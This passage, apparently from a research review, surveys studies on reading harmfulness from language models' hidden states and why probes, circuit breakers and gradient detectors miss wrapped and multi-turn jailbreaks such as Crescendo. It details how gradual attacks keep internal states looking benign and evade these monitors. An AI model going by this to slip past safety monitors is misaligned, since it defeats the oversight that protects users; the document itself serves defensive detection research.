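| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 |

The last-token probes catch about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests in a wrapper. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but it would also flag more benign prompts, and the probes already flag between a quarter and a third of those. The probes also caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop.

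Widening the probe doesn't reliably improve detection. The probe first reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers, and Doda tried widths up to 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3.

Doda's calculations suggest that the probes missed these jailbreaks because they had learned to detect how plain harmful requests differ from benign ones, and wrapped requests differ in other ways. A probe that reduces 4,096 numbers to 64 can respond to only a small part of the space, and Doda measured how much of each direction's squared length falls within that part. The share was 9% to 13% for the direction from benign to plain harmful prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from benign prompts to missed jailbreaks, not much more than the 1.6% average for a random direction.

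Doda next ran the same probes at every token of the missed prompts. In 279 of the 696 misses, the original harmful request appeared word for word inside the wrapper, which made it easy to locate. All 279 scored above the threshold somewhere within the request and below it at the last token of the prompt. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the score at the last token averaged 0.174. Plain harmful requests kept a high score to the end.

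High scores earlier in a jailbreak prompt are weak evidence that the model registered the harm and then lost track of it, because benign prompts also produce high scores before the last token. On Llama, the highest score at any token of an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. A system that flagged a prompt whenever any token scored high would flag every jailbreak in the test, but also every benign prompt. The probes learned from last tokens, so their scores at other positions may not mean much. The jailbreak result does still show that the last token leaves out some information.

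The misses may have another explanation. If states near the end of the prompt reflect the model's decision, as Zhao and colleagues found, a probe there should miss exactly the jailbreaks that the model is about to answer. Comparing the missed prompts with the model's replies would test this, but Doda doesn't report that comparison.

The sequence model looks at how the states change over the user's text. It works in four steps:

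1. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers.
2. Doda fits a hidden Markov model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts. This kind of model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions (two, in this case), each of which tends to produce its own range of values.
3. A second hidden Markov model learns from the benign prompts in the same way.
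4. For a new prompt, the score compares how probable the sequence is under each model.

For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is:

s(z) = (1/T) × [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | benign)]

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, with a log-probability of −3,200 under the harmful model and −3,240 under the benign one. The difference is 40, and dividing it by the number of tokens, T, gives a score of 1. This division keeps a prompt from getting an extreme score just because it is long. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

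The sequence model recovered 236 of the 250 misses on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3, and it flagged fewer benign prompts than the last-token probe. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector. It hasn't been tested against attackers who adapt to it, and longer prompts of the same type still tend to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of up to 0.48).

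A more serious gap is that the test has no harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, so the sequence model could do well by detecting the wrapper. Doda also doesn't compare the sequence model with a plain average of the states across tokens, so it's unclear whether the order of the states matters.

Other evidence on averaging is mixed. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tested a small state-space model, which reads text through a running summary instead of attention. On 200 prompts, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of only 0.718, while a probe on the average of all tokens did much better. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found the opposite in standard chat models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the last token had an F1 of 86.3 out of 100, and the average of all tokens had 84.1. F1 combines the share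 of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The difference between the two studies may arise because attention lets the last token draw directly on everything before it. But adding 200 tokens of harmless text after a jailbreak lowered the last-token F1 to 81.5.

### From layer to layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tracked the last token's hidden state through every layer of four small models from different families. At each layer, they fitted a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts, giving less weight to numbers in the state that vary widely within each group. They then took the cosine between the state and that direction.

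In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above 0.4. Scores for benign prompts stayed around zero. The timing depended on the kind of harm, with jailbreaks first passing a set threshold at about layer 7 and prompts involving social stereotypes at about layer 19. Mohammad and Bayazıt take this to mean that the model processes wording first and intent later.

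They also built a detector from seven features of the curve, including its final value, its steadiness and the layer where it first rises. On OLMo2-7B the detector had an average F1 of 89.3, compared with 87.8 for the final value alone. On jailbreaks the gap was slightly larger, 98.4 compared with 96.3. The shape of the curve therefore adds a little, but the last layer contains most of the information.

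A control experiment weakens the interpretation further. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the fitted directions with random ones, the detector still reached an F1 of 77 to 80, so most of its performance evidently doesn't depend on finding a direction for harm. The rise is also partly a product of the method. Because they fit a new direction at every layer, a rising score may mean only that the two groups become easier to separate, rather than that one signal grows. Their theoretical argument doesn't resolve this, since it assumes that harmful prompts' scores increase with depth. The paper appeared at a workshop, and an independent replication would help.

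Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, reports a different pattern for jailbreaks in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The study has 300 sets of prompts, 60 of them jailbreaks. Each set contains a benign prompt, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase. At each of the 80 layers, the score is:

distance(benign, harmful variant) − distance(benign, paraphrase)

Subtracting the second distance removes some of the effect of merely changing the wording. For ordinary harmful prompts, the score peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

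One interpretation is that the model detects the attack and later layers override the detection. Hoffend also suggests that the odd structure of jailbreak prompts could produce the drop, that the model could be switching from treating the prompt as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow, or that the text could be harder to predict. The study did not include harmless questions in jailbreak-style formatting, which would be the most helpful control.

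Another problem is that the "benign" prompt and the harmful variant in Hoffend's published jailbreak example contain the same question and differ only in the wrapper. The score therefore measures how the model processes the wrapper, and a drop in the late layers is weak evidence about harm. Hoffend also measures the model's state one token into the reply, when it may reflect the model's decision as much as its view of the request. The study covers one model and has not been replicated, so its finding is best treated as a hypothesis.

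There is better evidence that models process harm and refusal at different depths. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages, using 100 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in six languages. The study first used a probe to identify each prompt's language from the model's hidden states. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle of the network seems to carry meaning in a form that depends less on the language.

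Harm becomes readable in the same middle layers and in nearly the same direction across languages. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The change that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to this direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It grows from 13.7 units at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, late in the network.

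Steering experiments support the idea that the middle layers matter. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts in Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 throughout the reply. The model then refused 65% of these prompts and 4% of benign ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. When they varied the layer, the refusal rate was 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The layer 10 rate differs from the earlier 65%, so the exact rates are uncertain. Adding the direction during a single pass had no lasting effect, which fits other evidence that refusal forms partly while the model writes.

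The finding could explain why models refuse less often in some languages. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. If the model detects harm equally well in every language, the failure must lie in turning detection into refusal. But detection isn't quite equal even in Sarvam-30B, where the English direction is about 1.5 times as long as the others and probes are about seven percentage points more accurate in English. The measurements of the shared harmfulness direction also come only from Sarvam-30B.

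Other evidence also supports the finding that refusal emerges late in the network. In the 15 models that Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested, readings at the last token of the prompt were nearly independent of the model's decision in the first 30% of the network, where Π was at or below 0.01. Π began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through and reached 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers, so someone who compared them only at layer 12 might mistake them for one signal.

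Balani and Panda (2026) challenge the claim that languages share a harmfulness signal in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, its AUROC was still 0.993 in French but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to chance. A second model showed the same pattern.

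Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The two studies cover different languages and models, so both could be right about their own cases. Balani and Panda also measured at the last token of the whole prompt, where the signal may also reflect the model's decision to refuse. Their description of the data is muddled, since it once calls the prompts labelled harmful "safe requests".

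The best layer for reading harm was also later when harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, harm was easiest to read at layer 13 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and at layer 23 when they resembled harmful ones. In Aya-Expanse-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer moved from 3 to 20. In these models, a layer chosen using easy examples would be 10 to 17 layers too early for hard ones.

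## Does the harmfulness signal grow or shrink as an attack proceeds?

Two studies of hidden states found opposite trends. In one, a probe scored a harmful reply as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it. In the other, conversations with harmful goals became easier to distinguish from benign ones as they went on. Both results can be true because the studies read different tokens with different instruments. Together they suggest that gradual attacks move the hidden states away from what a detector fitted on single messages would classify as harmful, but that harmful and benign conversations still differ in some other way. The evidence for the movement is stronger than the evidence for the remaining difference.

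### The same reply with more history behind it

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, wanted to know why a defence that stops most single-message jailbreaks does little against Crescendo, the attack that escalates gradually from harmless questions. The defence, known as circuit breakers, comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It fine-tunes the model on harmful text with a penalty on the hidden states:

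penalty = max(0, cos(original model's state, new model's state))

The penalty reaches zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one. States that used to lead to harmful text then lead the model to refuse or produce nonsense.

On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the success rate of single-message attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and one set of plain harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Crescendo automatically against the model with and without circuit breakers, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time without circuit breakers and 54.2% of the time with them.

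The two tests used different goals and judges, so 54.2% and 3.8% aren't directly comparable. It is safer to compare the reductions within each test. Circuit breakers reduced the number of successful single-message attacks by about 90%, but successful Crescendo attacks by only about 16%. The automatic judge also sometimes disagreed with the researchers' definition of success, so for the hidden-state analysis they carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each one worked.

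They then took the final harmful reply from each attack and varied how much of the conversation came before it. With k = 1, the model processes only the last exchange, meaning the final user message and the reply to it. With k = 2, it also processes the exchange before that, and so on up to the full conversation. The reply's wording stays the same, so any change in its hidden states must come from the earlier text.

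Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe for each model to read those states. They used reply tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign prompt–reply pairs, the same data used to train the circuit breakers. The probes read layer 31 of the original model and layer 20 of the hardened one, where the defence acts. They correctly classified 99.7% of held-out tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

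In both models, the share of reply tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as k rose, usually with a sharp drop between k = 1 and k = 2. The exception was an attack about firearms, which may differ too much from the harmful training examples. With the full conversation included, the tokens of the harmful reply lay closer to the benign training data than to the harmful training data.

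Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed what came before the reply in three other ways:

| Text before the final reply | Share of reply tokens classified as harmful |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | Low |
| Full conversation, pasted into one user message | Nearly the same |
| Full conversation, with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some attacks, little changed in others |
| A direct request for the harmful content | Much higher |

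Four of the five attacks still worked when the researchers sent the whole conversation as one message (second row), which suggests that the division into turns hardly matters. In the masking test, the model's own earlier replies sometimes helped make the final one look benign. When masking made little difference, the user's messages were probably responsible. The largest effect is in the last row, where the same words look harmful after an explicit request and mostly benign after a gradual approach.

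Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that no single message in the conversation contains much explicit harm, so the model's hidden states stay in a benign region throughout, even when the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful reply.

The evidence fits this explanation but has several gaps. All five attacks succeeded against a model whose defence reacts to states that resemble the harmful training data. An attack that produced such states would probably have failed and never entered the sample, so a low reading in the hardened model partly reflects how the researchers chose the attacks. The original model shows the same trend, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

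The probe may also measure something other than harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Some harmful training examples contained only the harmful reply, because the developers of circuit breakers had removed the user requests to get past the model's refusals. The benign examples included ordinary instructional conversations. A probe trained on this data could learn that a normal conversation before a reply is a sign of harmlessness, and its score would then fall as k rose, whatever the reply contained. High accuracy on held-out tokens doesn't rule this out, because those tokens come from the same two datasets.

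Without a set of benign conversations for comparison, we can't tell whether harmful and benign replies became harder to distinguish or whether the scores for both shifted together. If the score for a benign reply also fell with more history, the drop would be weak evidence about attacks.

The design also adds earlier turns before one finished reply instead of following the attack from turn to turn, so it can't show whether the model's third reply looked more harmful than its second.

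The harmfulness signal stays low in the five Crescendo attacks, which is more surprising because it recovers in some single-message jailbreaks once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues fitted a separate harmfulness direction on the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. Replies to successful persona and rewriting attacks scored about the same as other harmful replies, even though the rewriting attack had lowered the signal in the prompt. Replies to requests disguised as code scored lower, but still above benign replies.

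Part of that contrast comes from differences in measurement. Chua and colleagues took each group's reading at the token where it peaked, while Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the share of all reply tokens above a threshold. A reply with a few strongly harmful tokens and many neutral ones would score high on Chua's measure and low on Bullwinkel's.

### The user's messages, turn by turn

Husieva and Alvarez read the user's side of the conversation instead. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three automated attacks: Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack. X-Teaming plans a strategy and then carries it out, and ActorAttack approaches the goal indirectly through a network of related characters. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages, and each attempt lasted up to ten turns.

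To separate harm in the latest message from harm in what came before it, Husieva and Alvarez gave the model four versions of the input:

- **Full context** contains the whole conversation up to the current user message.
- **No context** contains only the current user message. If harm is just as easy to read here, the history adds nothing.
- **Neutral context** puts the harmful goal, stated plainly, after a number of harmless filler turns. The goal sits as deep in the conversation as it would in a real attack, but nothing has led up to it.
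- **Compressed context** joins the whole conversation into one user message, which keeps the content and removes the boundaries between turns.

A direction fitted on single messages might fail in a conversation because the history changes the hidden states of the current message, or because attackers write messages that don't look like direct requests. If only the second reason applied, removing the history would make little difference.

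They also computed four directions, each a difference of means:

| Direction | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message | Harmful and benign goals, each presented alone | Last instruction token |
| Depth control | The same goals after harmless filler turns | Last instruction token |
| Final-turn | The last user message of attacks and of benign dialogues | Last instruction token |
| Outcome | Successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn token |

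The paper is inconsistent about which token its main result comes from. The abstract places the growing separation at the end-of-turn token, but the methods section defines all the harmfulness directions at the last instruction token and uses the end-of-turn token only for the outcome direction. These definitions are specific and match the figure captions, so the main result almost certainly comes from the last instruction token.

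The token position matters because Zhao and colleagues found that states at the end of the prompt mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. If the growing separation were at the end-of-turn token, it might just mean that the model was getting closer to refusing.

The AUROC for telling harmful from benign conversations rose from the early turns to the middle and late ones. The rise was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and for the final-turn direction. Middle and late layers gave the best separation. AUROC was highest with full context, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally lowered it. The history therefore seems to affect how the model represents the current message.

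This is good evidence that the hidden states contain more information about the goal late in an attack than early on, but weaker evidence that the model's recognition of harm grows.

The first explanation for the rise is that attackers become more explicit. A Crescendo attack starts with weakly suspicious questions and ends close to the harmful goal, so a person reading only the text would also find the later messages easier to classify. Husieva and Alvarez suggest this explanation themselves. Running a text-only classifier on the same conversations would show how much of the rise comes from more explicit wording.

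The final-turn direction also has an advantage on final turns because it comes from similar text. The depth control did worse than the final-turn direction, so depth alone can't explain the advantage. But the control comes from plainly stated goals, which don't match the style of the attackers' messages, so style could still explain part of it.

The benign test conversations may also have been too easy to distinguish from the attacks. Husieva and Alvarez matched harmful and benign goals by topic when they fitted the directions, but not when they tested the directions. Most of the 50 benign test goals are everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey or why Napoleon invaded Russia. As the conversations continue, the benign ones go further into these everyday topics, while the attacks go further into weapons or fraud. The separation between the two groups could grow because their topics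 become clearer, even if the way the model represents harm doesn't change.

### What the refusal-related direction shows

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. They found only weak cosine similarity between the harmfulness directions and the outcome direction, which they take as a sign that the model represents harm and refusal partly separately even in long conversations.

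That fits the evidence from single messages, but the outcome direction is only an indirect measure of refusal. Husieva and Alvarez count an attack as successful if a judge scores the model's last reply at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A failed attack may end in a vague or useless answer rather than a refusal. The label applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which messages the model refused.

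The two kinds of direction also come from different tokens, which makes a low cosine between them harder to interpret. Directions taken at different positions might not line up even if harm and refusal were closely linked. The difference in tokens also complicates the finding that harmfulness directions separated harmful conversations from benign ones better than the outcome direction did. The outcome direction compares successful attacks with failed ones, and both groups have harmful goals, so there was little reason to expect it to separate the conversations well. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two tokens carries more information about harm.

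A direction fitted on one attack worked best on conversations from that attack. Directions from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while those from X-Teaming were nearly perpendicular to both. This suggests that multi-turn attacks don't share one new harmfulness direction that a detector could learn once. It could also mean that each direction partly captures the attacker's writing style.

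### How far do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | All tokens of the final reply | Last token of each user message |
| Instrument | Fixed probe trained on single exchanges | Several directions, including one refitted on attacks |
| Measure | Share of tokens above a threshold | Ranking of harmful above benign conversations |
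| What varies | Amount of history before one fixed reply | Stage of the conversation |
| Benign conversations | None | Yes |
| Attacks | Five successful Crescendo attacks | Three attack methods, many attempts |

The same hidden states can give opposite results depending on the choice of instrument and measure. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that a researcher fits a direction on single messages. Harmful messages average (2, 0) and benign ones average (0, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the threshold is halfway between the averages, at 1.

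Late in a multi-turn attack, the harmful states average (−0.2, 1.5), and benign conversations of the same length average (−0.3, 0.1). The old axis measures only the first coordinate, on which the two averages differ by just 0.1 and both look benign.

Refitting the direction on these conversations uses the new difference of means, (0.1, 1.4). Its length is about 1.40, so the unit vector is roughly (0.07, 1.00). On this axis the harmful states score 1.48 and the benign ones 0.08.

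To see the change over time, suppose that early in the attack the harmful states averaged (0.6, 0.5), with the benign average the same as before. If individual states scatter around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension, the results are:

| Stage | Harmful states above the old threshold | AUROC, old axis | AUROC, new axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 21% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
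| Late | Under 1% | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Researchers studying the same conversations would report that the harmfulness signal faded if they used the old axis and that it grew if they used the new one.

The example shows that the two findings are compatible, not that this is what happened. Husieva and Alvarez found that the rise was strongest for the final-turn direction, which suggests that the single-message direction also improved somewhat as attacks went on, whereas the old axis in the example gets worse. If the single-message direction does improve on the user's tokens, a change of axis can't be the whole explanation, and the difference between the user's tokens and the reply's tokens must matter too.

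Removing the history made the reply look more harmful in the first study and made the user's message harder to classify in the second. This may be because the final reply contains the harmful content in full and the history can make it seem innocent, while a user's message such as "Can you say more about the second one?" means almost nothing without the history.

The results on compression are harder to reconcile. Pasting the conversation into a single message barely changed the readings in the first study but lowered AUROC in the second. The first study's probe may already have classified few tokens as harmful with the full conversation, leaving little room for compression to lower the share. Compression may also affect the last instruction token more than the reply, because that token now ends one very long message instead of a short one, in a format unlike that of the conversations the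 directions came from. Or compression may have moved the benign conversations closer to the harmful ones, which the first study couldn't detect because it had no benign conversations. Neither study tests these explanations.

### A fixed reading on the user's side

Neither study focuses on how well a fixed, single-message reading works on the user's messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of hidden states. GradSafe adds a word of agreement after the user's text and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. Harmful prompts tend to call for similar changes, so GradSafe scores a new text by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. That average plays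 the same role as a fixed harmfulness direction.

The detector sees only the user's messages. It scores each message alone, or in groups of consecutive messages, and keeps the highest score in the conversation. Sheta and colleagues also tried scoring all the messages at once. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the benign conversations were 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. Here are the AUROCs:

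| Attacks | One message at a time | Groups of three | All messages at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In attacks written by people, the harmfulness signal remains but weakens with more context. In Crescendo attacks, the signal from a single message separates attacks from ordinary conversations no better than chance, and with more context, successful attacks score as less harmful than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the attacker's formal, neutral wording produces a weaker signal than the emotional or sensitive discussions in real chats, and that harmless early messages dilute it further.

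The Crescendo conversations were also shorter, averaging about three user messages, while many WildChat conversations had seven or more. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score, which could push the benign conversations up the ranking. But the version that scores all the messages at once doesn't take a maximum, and its AUROC is just as low, so this effect can't be the main cause.

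These results are strong evidence that detectors built for single messages can fail on gradual attacks. They agree with Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, although they come from the user's side and from a different signal. Kramár and colleagues also say that probes struggle in long and multi-turn conversations.

The results also cast doubt on the size of the growth that Husieva and Alvarez measured. Sheta and colleagues replaced the real benign conversations with 183 that a language model wrote on topics such as cooking and travel. The AUROC for human-written attacks, taken in groups of three messages, then rose from 0.76 to 0.98. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real benign ones. Husieva and Alvarez's benign dialogues, which an automated attacker generated from everyday questions, resemble the artificial set more than the real one.

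Replacing the single-message reference with one built from multi-turn attacks didn't clearly help either. When Sheta and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, the AUROC went from 0.78 to 0.75. The sample is too small to make that difference meaningful or to rule out a useful new axis. On Qwen2.5-7B the pattern was different. Scoring all the messages together worked best, with an AUROC of 0.59, but no version was much better than chance. Context may therefore dilute the signal only in some models.

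Earlier turns weaken some readings more than others. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a system with a gate that opens when the model's state at the last token resembles a refusal. The gate opened for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone, and for 89.5% of the same requests sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic. A short, harmless history seems to do little to hide an explicit harmful request, which fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' view that gradual attacks work because they avoid explicit requests. But the gate measures a refusal signal rather than harmfulness itself, and the test included only one earlier exchange.

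### Can a direction reverse its meaning?

In the invented example, the old axis stops separating the two groups. An AUROC well below 0.5, like the one for Crescendo in the test by Sheta and colleagues, means the ranking has partly reversed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar can happen to other properties in hidden states.

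They fitted a direction for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with no conversation before them. They then replayed a conversation, asked questions at different points, and computed:

margin = sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

A positive margin means the direction still ranks true answers above false ones. In a role-played conversation about whether the model is conscious, the margin became negative for questions about consciousness but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. A direction for ethics also reversed after a short exchange in which the user told the model to give the opposite of its real answers.

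Lampinen and colleagues tried to prevent this by including that exchange in the training data. The new direction no longer reversed in that exchange, but it still reversed in the role-played conversations. A detector refitted on one attack may similarly fail on others, which would be consistent with the uneven transfer between attacks that Husieva and Alvarez found.

Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, so the reversal doesn't depend on the model having written its side of the conversation. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states adapt to the role it is playing. This explanation fits poorly with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that pasting the whole conversation into one user message makes almost no difference, because the earlier replies are then no longer presented as the model's own. The two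 studies measured different properties in different models, so the role a model plays may matter for factual accuracy but not for harm.

Model size may also matter. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version. Both of the main studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models companies deploy are generally much larger. If the trend with size holds for harmfulness, which nobody has tested, a fixed probe could become less reliable in larger models.

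### What would decide between the explanations

The most useful experiment would apply both methods to the same conversations. It would need successful attacks, failed attacks, and benign conversations that match the attacks in length and topic, including some real discussions of sensitive subjects. At every turn, the researchers would read the last instruction token, the end-of-turn token and the tokens of the reply. They would use two directions at each position: one fitted on single messages and one fitted on multi-turn conversations from a different attack method. And they would report raw scores as well as AUROC. The possible results would point to different explanations:

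| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old direction gets worse and the new one improves, at every position | The harmfulness signal has moved to another axis |
| Both directions improve on the user's messages and get worse on the replies | The position of the reading explains the conflict |
| No direction separates harmful replies from benign ones | The harm is no longer readable in the replies, at least with a linear method |
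| A classifier that reads only the text improves just as much | Later messages are more explicit, and the hidden states may add little |

Researchers still need a control for the replies, such as placing the same harmful reply after a gradual attack and after an unrelated harmless conversation of equal length. If the probe's reading falls equally in both cases, the probe is reacting to the length or format of the conversation. A larger fall after the attack would support Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation.

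Both main studies measure correlations, so even a clear result would not show whether the signal affects what the model does. A direction can separate harmful conversations from benign ones almost perfectly without affecting the model's decision, because the groups also differ in topic, tone and many other properties. To test causation, researchers would have to strengthen the proposed harmfulness signal during an attack and check whether the model starts to refuse. As a control, they would add a random direction of the same size.

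Researchers would also have to repeat the test at several turns, because Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An intervention that makes a model more cautious at the second turn might not do so at the eighth.

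## Can an attack be recognised before the harmful request arrives?

An attack can sometimes be recognised before the harmful request arrives, mainly when the attacker first spends several turns steering the conversation. Detectors get their best results on conversations that language models wrote. On real conversations, they miss many more attacks, and a system that raises the alarm after any one suspicious turn can flag a large share of harmless users.

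### Measuring movement between turns

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) measures how far a model's hidden state moves from one turn to the next, rather than where it lies along a harmfulness direction. The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, changes course and then escalates pushes the state through several regions, so the state moves further than it would in an ordinary conversation.

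Each time the user sends a message, the model processes the whole conversation so far, and Kulkarni records the last token's hidden state at one middle-to-late layer. Eight user turns therefore give a path of eight points. Five numbers describe the path up to turn t, where v(t) is the state at that turn. The last column gives their values at the end of a two-dimensional path through (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 10):

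| Number | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Length of v(t) − v(t − 1) | 6 |
| Cosine similarity | cos(v(t), v(t − 1)) | 0.94 |
| Total path | Sum of all steps so far | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Acceleration | This step minus the one before | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Mean step | Total path divided by t − 1 | 11 / 2 = 5.5 |

Total path differs from the distance between where the state starts and where it ends. A state that went from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and back would have a total path of 10, but that distance would be 0. The total never falls, so it tends to be larger in longer conversations, whatever they are about.

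A classifier made of 300 small decision trees uses the hidden state and the five numbers to estimate the probability that the current turn is adversarial. The system flags the conversation if that probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

### Results on generated conversations

Kulkarni had a large language model write 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The test set has 597 attacks of six kinds and 200 benign conversations. Many of the benign conversations are about subjects such as network security, so a detector could mistake them for attacks.

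On Gemma 3 27B, the classifier caught 76.2% of the attacks from the hidden state alone. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with 3.5% false positives. Both versions use the same threshold, but their false-positive rates may differ, so some of the gain may come from flagging more readily.

The five numbers alone caught 89.6%, but in a separate test on four models, classifiers that used only these numbers flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations. Benign conversations evidently move a lot too, so the classifier needs the hidden state itself to tell them apart from attacks.

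The labels matter as much as the features. Each turn in the generated data is labelled benign, pivoting or adversarial, where pivoting means steering toward the harmful goal without yet asking for it. Classifiers trained on these labels caught 96% to 98% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.5% to 2%. Classifiers trained with a single label for each conversation caught every attack but also flagged 50% to 59% of benign conversations. A single label marks an attack's harmless opening questions as adversarial, so the classifier probably learns to flag ordinary questions.

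Kulkarni credits the three-phase scheme, but the comparison changes two things at once. Marking each turn as benign or adversarial might have worked just as well, and no result isolates the effect of the pivoting label. That label is also the least certain, because when three other language models relabelled 531 turns, their agreement with the original labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 to 0.69) was weakest on pivoting.

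### How early the alarm comes

Lead time is the first adversarial turn minus the first flagged turn. If the harmful request comes at turn 9 and the alarm at turn 7, the lead time is 2. Kulkarni measured it on the original attacks, which average 1.9 pivoting turns, and on 329 new ones with an average of 6.7:

| Model | Flagged early, short steering | Mean lead | Flagged early, long steering | Mean lead |
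|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 0.18 | 66% | 1.25 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 0.31 | 77% | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 0.22 | 80% | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.13 | 83% | 1.56 |

A longer steering phase gives the system more chances to raise an alarm. If every pivoting turn had the same independent chance of triggering one, the results for short steering would imply a chance of about 13% per turn, and early detection would reach about 62% over 6.7 turns. Most of the improvement could therefore come from extra chances rather than a clearer signal. All 329 new conversations are attacks, so the test doesn't measure how many benign conversations of that length the system would flag.

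Early detection depends heavily on the kind of attack. On Llama, the classifier flagged 44% of gradual escalations early but only about 15% of attacks that misuse tools, plant false context or split the goal into fragments. For attacks that misuse tools or plant false context, the average alarm came after the first adversarial turn.

"Early" is also used loosely here. In one published example, the model refuses to answer a question labelled as pivoting. An alarm on that question would count as early, even though the user has already asked for something the model won't provide.

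### Results on real conversations

A classifier trained only on the generated data flagged 99.1% of the benign conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. Kulkarni then trained on three sources together: the generated set, 1,200 real chats, and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. The best result was on Qwen 2.5 32B, with 89.4% of attacks caught and 2.4% false positives. The separate results for each source are much less even:

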